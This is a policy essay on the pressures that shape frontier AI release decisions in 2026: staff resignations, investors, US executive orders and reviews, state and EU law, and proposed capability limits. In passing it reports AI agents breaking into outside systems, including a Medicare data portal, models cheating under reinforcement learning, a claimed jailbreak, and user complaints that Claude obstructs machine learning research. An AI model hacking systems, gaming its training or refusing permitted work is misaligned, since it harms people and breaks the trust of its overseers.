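| Supporting California's AI safety law, SB 53 | Makes some reporting compulsory for competitors too |
| Supporting export controls on chips | None |
| Publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | None |
| Contributing 5% in stock to a public benefit fund | None |

Some of Anthropic's positions cost it more than others. Supporting export controls may benefit the company, because they hamper its Chinese competitors. Its dispute with the Pentagon looks much more expensive. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic said this would reduce its revenue that year by billions of dollars. The biological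 safeguards continue to put Anthropic at a disadvantage, since Amodei says competitors use them as a selling point against it.

Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial and doubts they were a scheme, but thinks other considerations, not all of them public, forced Anthropic to make several of them. Both lists can be accurate. A company may give up sales to make one model safer while spending heavily to build the next one faster, so the number of good decisions is a poor measure of the total risk.

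David Bau's *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026) gives a more favourable reading. Bau, an AI researcher, had always found Amodei's reasoning a little odd, even convenient, and had thought OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019 was theatre, because the company gave up nothing. Mythos changed Bau's mind because the danger had appeared in Anthropic's own laboratory and the company limited access even though a great deal of money was at stake.

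In April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced the restriction, Bau predicted that Wall Street and the national security establishment would press for a quick end to it. Anthropic made the models generally available on June 9, eight days after it confidentially submitted a draft share filing. The company says it lifted the restriction because its safeguards had improved. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but also with pressure from investors.

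### Researchers who resign

Skilled researchers are scarce, so a developer has reason to listen to them. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Coxon's announcement on X got 159 million views (Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*). Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, 2026, *AISN #81*).

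In a television interview that month, Amodei said that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. Soares argues that a company that builds dangerous technology because it expects to do so more safely than others has a special duty to try to change the situation that makes this necessary.

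By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI, had made a similar complaint when he left in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products.

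On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), urging safety-minded staff to quit. Departures can slow a developer's work, and people who have left can speak more freely. But the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation then loses its best internal critics.

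Suppose 300 of a developer's 1,000 researchers would object to a careless release. If half of them resign and the company replaces them with people who would not object, the share of objectors falls from 30% to 15%. Their resignations help only if the publicity and lost work restrain the company more than those 150 people could have from inside. That is more likely when managers are already ignoring them, and when they leave together and explain why.

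The order of events in autumn 2026 is suggestive.

| Date | Pressure from staff and critics | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | Coxon resigned | |
| September 12 | | Amodei proposed that developers coordinate their pace |
| End of September | | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Early October | Robinson's resignation became public | |
| October 8 | Bengio called on staff to leave | |
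| November 18 | Critics published a statement against Anthropic | |
| November 30 | | Anthropic announced its delays |

Amodei also said on November 30 that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff in recent months to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. This is close to what a worried employee might ask for, and it slows the company somewhat.

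But the resignations are only one possible explanation for these decisions. The Hugging Face breach in July had already alarmed both companies, OpenAI cancelled its model because of failed tests, and Anthropic had been calling for a coordinated slowdown since June. The publicity probably made the decisions easier to defend inside the companies, but it is harder to argue that the companies would not have made them without it.

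### Why staff do not always push for caution

Most of the staff did not resign, and some of their reasons for staying have nothing to do with safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF* is a critical post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible. It says many of Anthropic's employees share the movement's values, so the company has to appear to follow those values to keep its staff. But the post doubts that concern for appearances would determine the company's most important decisions.

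Employees also own shares, so a profitable release can make them richer. Even those who plan to give the money away have this incentive, because more valuable shares mean larger donations. Anthropic matches some of its employees' donations, which led to $2 billion in charges in the third quarter of 2026.

The most dramatic use of staff power came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. The episode showed that staff can defeat a board that tries to restrain a company's leaders. It was not a vote against safety, because the board had not accused Altman of releasing an unsafe model.

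Anthropic's employees have some formal power of the same kind. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's October share filing allows the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. Whether this makes Anthropic more careful depends on what the employees want at the time.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop its promise to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark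 among the signers. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to the organisers' *AISN #86* (2026).

The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They could agree that Anthropic had contradicted itself without agreeing on what it should do instead. The statement criticized only Anthropic, although the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had ranked it above its competitors. This may have been a good tactic, because a developer that markets itself as responsible has more to lose from such an accusation. But if only companies that claim to be careful face such criticism, others may conclude that it is safer to make no promises.

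A protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on November 19 did not seem to bother investors. More than 100 protesters, with Coxon among the speakers, demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build more capable successors. Anthropic's shares closed that day 17% above their offer price, although American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company had raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had ever raised by going public (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

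### Customers who want fewer restrictions

According to Amodei, customers can reward careful developers. Some businesses pay for reliability and security. But customers also notice when a model refuses to help with a task, and much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to people who never use the model.

In November 2026 Pietro Schirano, a software developer, complained that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine learning research. Schirano had built a tool that sends such work to other models, including OpenAI's Astra (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research while the model is running. But it had limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's research skills during training.

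If these limits slow self-improving AI, they are a safety measure that is losing Anthropic customers. They could also make it harder for competitors to use Claude to improve their own models. Wright (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* that critics suspect Anthropic of protecting its commercial interests. One test of this suspicion is whether Anthropic accepts the same limits on its own researchers. It partly does, because it is trying a 14-day wait before using a new model for research, but its staff get the full abilities afterwards.

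Customers also care about price. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Meta and Microsoft cut back on Claude that autumn, which Parekh (2026), in *'Having Their Say' in AI*, treats as a budget decision. A developer that must lower its prices to keep customers has less money for safeguards that those customers did not ask for.

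### What six weeks might cost

We can estimate how much a delay matters to Anthropic from its amended securities filing of November 2. The main figures come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter |
| Operating result | Loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million |
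| Spending commitments | About $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit | $146.6 billion |

The operating loss includes the $2 billion of charges for matching donations, which used no cash. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's revenue averaged about $1.3 billion a week, so at that rate it could lose at most about $7.8 billion during a six-week delay. It would lose that much only if every customer stopped paying, but its existing models stayed on sale.

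But the effects could last longer than the delay. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the quarter, or about 3% a week. Suppose all this growth depended on new models and the delay pushed it back by six weeks. Revenue would then be about 16% lower than without the delay for as long as growth continued at that pace. With expected sales of $25 billion a quarter, the loss would be about $4 billion a quarter and would pass $7.8 billion in total within two quarters. The assumption is pessimistic, since much of the growth comes from customers using existing models more.

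Anthropic can afford such a loss. Its commitments put more pressure on it. Of these, it owes $70 billion within 12 months whether or not it releases a new model, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is about $1.35 billion a week, slightly more than its weekly revenue in the third quarter. Its reserves would cover about two years of payments at that rate, even without the money from the share sale.

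The whole $895 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing quickly for years. It could easily survive a six-week delay, but a pause of a year or two would be far harder, and it might need one if a model turned out to be really dangerous.

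The filing also ties Anthropic's growth to recursive self-improvement, the danger that worries its critics. Mowshowitz reads it as making self-improvement the core business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, a limit on self-improvement would threaten what Anthropic has offered its investors, unless the same limit applied to everyone.

### How investors react to warnings

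Shareholders usually have legal and practical ways to push a company towards profit, including the lawsuits that Karnofsky feared. Anthropic has some protection because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its owners' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to value the shares less. The founders also hold special shares that, on Mowshowitz's reading, let them largely run the company indefinitely, so other shareholders cannot easily replace them.

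Investors can still complain, sell their shares or refuse to provide more money. Axios reported in August 2026, citing The Information, that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about doom. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible and that it was unclear who else in the industry could speak so candidly.

When Anthropic announced its delays on November 30, its shares rose about 7% at the opening of trading. The most hopeful interpretation is that investors thought the company would be worth more if it was careful. That would seriously undermine the view that financial incentives always favour speed.

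There are other explanations. Six weeks is a short time for a company that investors expect to keep growing for decades. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may be why investors were buying. The rumours had some basis. On December 5, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A fairer test would compare several announcements of delays, by different developers, with how other AI shares moved on the same days.

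### Do warnings help to sell shares?

A warning about a powerful model also advertises it, so some people are suspicious of developers that warn often. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft filing on June 1. Three days later, it called for developers to set up a way to slow down or pause together. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) sets out the case that the two were connected. On that view, safety distinguishes Anthropic's brand, and the evidence that AI was becoming dangerous, such as Claude writing over 80% of the company's code, was also evidence that Anthropic's products were very good.

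Some critics cited by Fudan University had their own reasons to criticize Anthropic. Altman, who has called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", runs its main competitor. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks Anthropic wants regulation that would suppress cheaper open models. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the report a "bait and switch" because most of its evidence concerned programming tools working under human supervision. His objection does not depend on Anthropic's motives.

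Anthropic's warnings were probably not meant mainly to sell shares, because it neither emphasised them most to investors nor lost interest in them once it had the money. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company did tell investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz found that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic postponed a training run and paused some releases.

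This counts against the simplest version of the suspicion, though Anthropic may believe its warnings and also know that they help the business. A safety measure can protect the public even if the company profits from it, and the profit makes the measure easier to repeat. But investors see the announcement of a delay, not how much safer the delay made the model, so they can bid up the share price as much for a delay that didn't improve safety as for one that did.

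## What governments and voters have made developers do

Most of the people whom a dangerous release could harm do not work for the developer, buy its products or own its shares. They can influence the release only through a government, which usually takes four steps:

1. An incident or a warning reveals a danger.
2. The public, or a few powerful people, become worried about it.
3. Politicians respond with a law, an order or a phone call.
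4. The developer changes its plans.

Any of these steps can fail. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The public may also worry most about a lesser danger. A legislature may need years to pass a law, and although an official can make a request in an afternoon, the developer may refuse.

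### The voluntary order of June 2026

The Trump administration revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI on its first day and resisted most new rules. Mondaq (2026) attributes the Trump administration's later change of course to the abilities of new frontier models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026, a month after Anthropic restricted its Mythos models to cyber-defence partners, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

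Some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", after the American agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. President Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" (Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026)). The May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted a limit of 14 days. The signed version allows 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

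Trump signed it on June 2. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

- The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners.
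- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model, so in theory a developer could ignore the whole process.

### Anthropic refuses and OpenAI complies

Anthropic made its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models generally available on June 9. Another company then claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls, so Anthropic needed a licence before any foreigner could use them, even inside the United States. Anthropic said it had to cut off every customer to comply.

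Anthropic thought the alarm was exaggerated. According to Techopedia, the company said researchers could get the same behaviour from several other models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, the ban did little to keep that behaviour from attackers. Anthropic retrained a filter, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that it blocked the technique in more than 99% of attempts. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026).

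OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 at the time. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had been showing the model to officials for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve customers one by one. Lutnick reportedly phoned Sam Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval. On June 26 OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies.

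OpenAI described this arrangement differently to its staff and to the public. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to an article in The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). In public, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending against hackers.

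CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The general release came on July 9, thirteen days after the limited one. In another *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied to Axios that the government had approved the release, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

The official was right about the order, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic refuse a request and lose all its customers for two models. The government had shown that it could punish a release even though no law governed releases. The two-developer game predicts that a developer will comply when the penalty is large enough, as OpenAI did.

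The review seems to have changed the model as well as its release date. Altman said that officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve, according to Quartz (2026), and that the company made "many changes" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). Outsiders would need a list of the changes to judge whether they made GPT-5.6 safer or merely reassured the officials. Altman also had reason to be polite about the review, since OpenAI would need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

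This is the clearest case so far of a government delaying a frontier release, but it depended on the judgement of a few people who had published no standard. Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company, which would let the government profit from the releases it reviews.

### A private rulebook and a public accord

On August 4 the White House presented a handful of leading companies with the framework that the June order called for. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government does not plan to publish it. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps) that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define either condition. Developers can submit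 a nearly finished model for up to 30 days.

The developer's own staff would reportedly have only limited access to the model during the review, which would also reduce the danger from internal deployment.

People on both sides of the debate over regulation disliked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, said a rulebook that only technology companies can read does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants fewer rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

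The next agreement was public. On September 29, after several developers' models had broken into outside systems during tests, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

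1. Internal controls track a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking systems it should not touch.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

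The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that developers already followed several of the recommendations and their controls had still failed. The outside auditor and the board committee could help, because they bring in people who did not build the model. But none of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back, and more reports to a board help only if the board acts on them. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that leaders at OpenAI had dismissed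 internal safety concerns months before the first break-ins.

Signing the accord might still have some indirect legal effect. If a company advertised that it followed the accord but did not, a state could try to sue it for deceiving customers, as several states have done over ChatGPT.

### State laws

Three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares them, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the audits in Illinois.

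| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

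These laws require developers to disclose what they do, but none lets an official stop a release beforehand. Legislators have tried to go further. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar prohibition in the first version of the RAISE Act, which it passed in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed it.

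Disclosure can still influence a release. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model, so a three-week delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro could now break the law. The law also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, which had been voluntary promises. But a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic was therefore able to drop its promise to pause.

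The fines are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A developer that expected billions from a launch would not postpone it to avoid such a fine, although it might fear the publicity or having the violation used against it in a lawsuit. An auditor's report could matter more than the fine, since a developer that ignores a written warning is easier to sue if something goes wrong.

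### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document how they built a model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

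The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in all four quarters, 3% would be about $2 billion, enough to matter in a launch decision.

The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which no American state can do under the laws above. But a developer does not need its approval to release a model, so the Commission will usually act after people have started using it. The Commission's powers also cover only the European market, so a developer that finds the rules too demanding can sell the model elsewhere first. That protects Europeans from some misuse, but not from a hacker who uses the model in another country.

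### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

| Proposal | Main backer | How it differs |
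|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast abilities grow |

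When the evidence is unclear, such as when a test is unfinished, a developer that needs a regulator's approval may have to delay its launch, while one whose regulator only has the power to block releases can launch unless the regulator objects. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator could have held back GPT-6 Astra until the UK's AI Security Institute had finished its tests of monitoring.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, and at that pace it would release about seven more flagship models before then. A law aimed at today's models could therefore take effect too late for them, so it would have to give the regulator enough freedom to deal with models not yet built.

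Nolan reported in August that Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI because the public could see and question its work. This openness would avoid the main weakness of the GPT-5.6 review. But open procedures are slower than phone calls, and a regulator would still need emergency powers.

### What the midterms showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) calls AI a newly prominent issue. Candidates in both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills, which many people blame on data centres.

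Only the concern about children directly involves how developers distribute their models. If voters are worried about electricity bills, a politician can satisfy them by restricting data centres, without making any release safer. Such restrictions may slow AI development by making computing more expensive, but they would affect careful and careless developers alike.

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI seemed to decide votes only in some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favour safety rules did well. Politicians may conclude that they can support strict rules without losing their seats, which could matter more than how many voters chose a candidate because of AI.

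Transformer considers strong legislation much more likely as a result, although Trump would have to sign it or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. So far, the election has changed what developers can expect more than what they must do. Those expectations can still affect a release, because a company that thinks Congress is about to write rules has a reason to avoid an accident that would make them harsher, but also a reason to launch before they apply.

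### Developers that ask for rules

Some developers have asked governments to restrict them. Such a request can be both sincere and self-interested, since a rule that binds every competitor can leave them all better off, as in the two-developer game.

In June 2026 Amodei argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models and should require tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Two days after that article, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market, and Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. These positions can be consistent, because a company can favour a law with clear tests and still object to a letter from a minister that follows no such tests.

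In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law:

1. Developers assess the risks of the models they sell.
2. Testing and auditing check a developer's work.
3. Evaluators work inside each developer with nearly the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.
5. Government and industry control the pace at which the frontier advances.

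He also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and he does not want compliance with the law to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Both positions are hard to reconcile with the draft bill that Anthropic had circulated earlier in the autumn, which would have overridden important parts of state law. Either the company changed its position after the criticism, or its chief executive and its lobbyists wanted different things.

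Anthropic already lets in embedded evaluators and is trying out its 14-day wait, so a law requiring both would add little to its burden and more to its competitors'. The speed limit would constrain Anthropic too, because its plans for growth depend heavily on AI that improves itself.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside his company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's description of a race to the bottom but objects to letting the company that is winning it set the pace. Karpf's objection is a good reason for Congress to write its own law, but it doesn't justify rejecting an idea because Amodei proposed it.

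OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes its approach as "reverse federalism", in which national rules would build on recent and pending state laws. This would extend the states' disclosure duties nationwide, but if the federal law is to stop a release, Congress would have to add a power to block releases, which the states left out.

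### A limit measured by prediction

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed limits on AI itself. On November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on a stopping point based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026)). On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in AI's abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

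Under a plan from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, developers would not pass a first limit until their monitoring of models' behaviour reached a specific milestone. OpenAI reports its models' loss on private computer code that it keeps out of training. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of uncertainty. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely pieces of text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. Models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

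An advantage of this measure is that a company can estimate before a training run whether the model will cross the limit, because loss falls fairly predictably as developers add computing power. The company could then stop before spending the money or creating the danger, whereas most tests of dangerous abilities need a finished model.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 with the company's figures and several objections. Each company measures loss on its own code, so scores from different companies cannot be compared. Independent testers could solve this by testing every company's models on the same code and keeping that code secret from all the developers.

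Kaplan's objection about later training is harder to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of abilities. The difference came from training after the prediction stage, so a limit on loss would have applied equally to both models. Kaplan also argues that developers who had reached such a limit would rely more on reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI and Anthropic have both traced cheating by their models to reinforcement learning, which supports this argument.

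A workable limit would probably need several measures, including direct tests of what finished models can do, and somebody to check them. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's two essays name no outside verifier, while Kaplan suggests evaluators inside the companies. Without such checks, the agreement would be hard to sustain, as in the repeated game. Competition law is also an obstacle, unless a government imposes the limit or approves the agreement.

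### Who could lose from stricter rules

Rules can protect the leading companies. A $5 million yearly audit would cost a company with $50 million in annual revenue 10% of that revenue, but would cost Anthropic less than 0.01% of its revenue at its third-quarter rate. New York avoids most of this problem by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which the same audit would cost less than 1% of revenue.

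Secret and vague rules are more likely to lead to favouritism. Smaller developers told Nolan they worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies that had attended the briefing. Publishing the criteria would address much of this worry without weakening the tests. A limit on abilities could even help smaller companies at first, because the leaders would reach it sooner and have to wait. But once everybody had caught up, competition would depend more on price and existing customers, which would favour the largest companies again.

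Conflicting state rules impose costs too. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues for a federal law to avoid a costly patchwork. This makes sense for details such as the format of an incident report, but it is less convincing for the strength of the protection. A weak federal law that overrode the states would leave the public worse off than three similar state laws that a large company can follow at once. Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June that would have overridden certain state laws only temporarily.

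Delaying a model hurts everyone who would benefit from it. OpenAI's complaint about GPT-5.6 was fair, since defenders outside the approved group had to wait for a tool that could help them find flaws. But they waited 13 days, and by Altman's account the company used the review to make improvements. Anthropic's customers fared worse. For more than two weeks they lost tools they were already using, because an order about foreigners was so broad that Anthropic cut off Americans too. A review before release would have been less disruptive.

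The most common objection is that rules for American companies would help China. How much they would help depends on how long the delay is. If American developers lead by three months, a two-week review uses up about a sixth of the lead, while a six-month pause would lose it entirely unless Chinese developers paused as well. Amodei opposes a general pause partly for this reason. But he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve that lead. He also wants to coordinate with China on safety. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

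According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued with Anthropic's Dario Amodei about China and open models all year. Looser export controls would let Nvidia sell more chips, and tighter ones would weaken Anthropic's competitors, so neither executive is neutral.

American rules for American developers do little about a dangerous model released from China. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the August framework "was never going to be the right tool" for open Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The framework also leaves out American open models, so a developer can avoid its review by releasing a model openly, which is the only form of release that nobody can reverse.

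## Openly released models and less careful developers

A government review keeps a dangerous ability away from criminals only if every developer that could release it either goes through the review or is careful on its own. If Claude and ChatGPT refuse to help a criminal, the criminal can download an open model instead.

How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. If chatbots make lonely teenagers dependent on them, each developer's care protects its own users, so a company with half the market can prevent about half the harm. But someone who wants to misuse a model can pick the least guarded one that can do the job, so the other developers' care hardly matters. The same is true if a model escapes human control, since one escape could cause a catastrophe.

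### How the odds add up

Suppose n developers can each build a model with a certain dangerous ability, and each independently holds it back with probability q. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − qⁿ

| Developers able to build the model | Each 90% likely to hold back | Each 99% likely to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
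| 20 | 88% | 18% |

If ten developers are each 90% likely to hold back a model, there is about a 65% chance that at least one releases it. Nobody can recall a model released with open weights, so one such release makes the ability permanently available.

Developers see similar test results, so a danger that is obvious to one will be obvious to most. Because their decisions are not independent, the true odds are better than those in the table. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance of a release would be only 10%.

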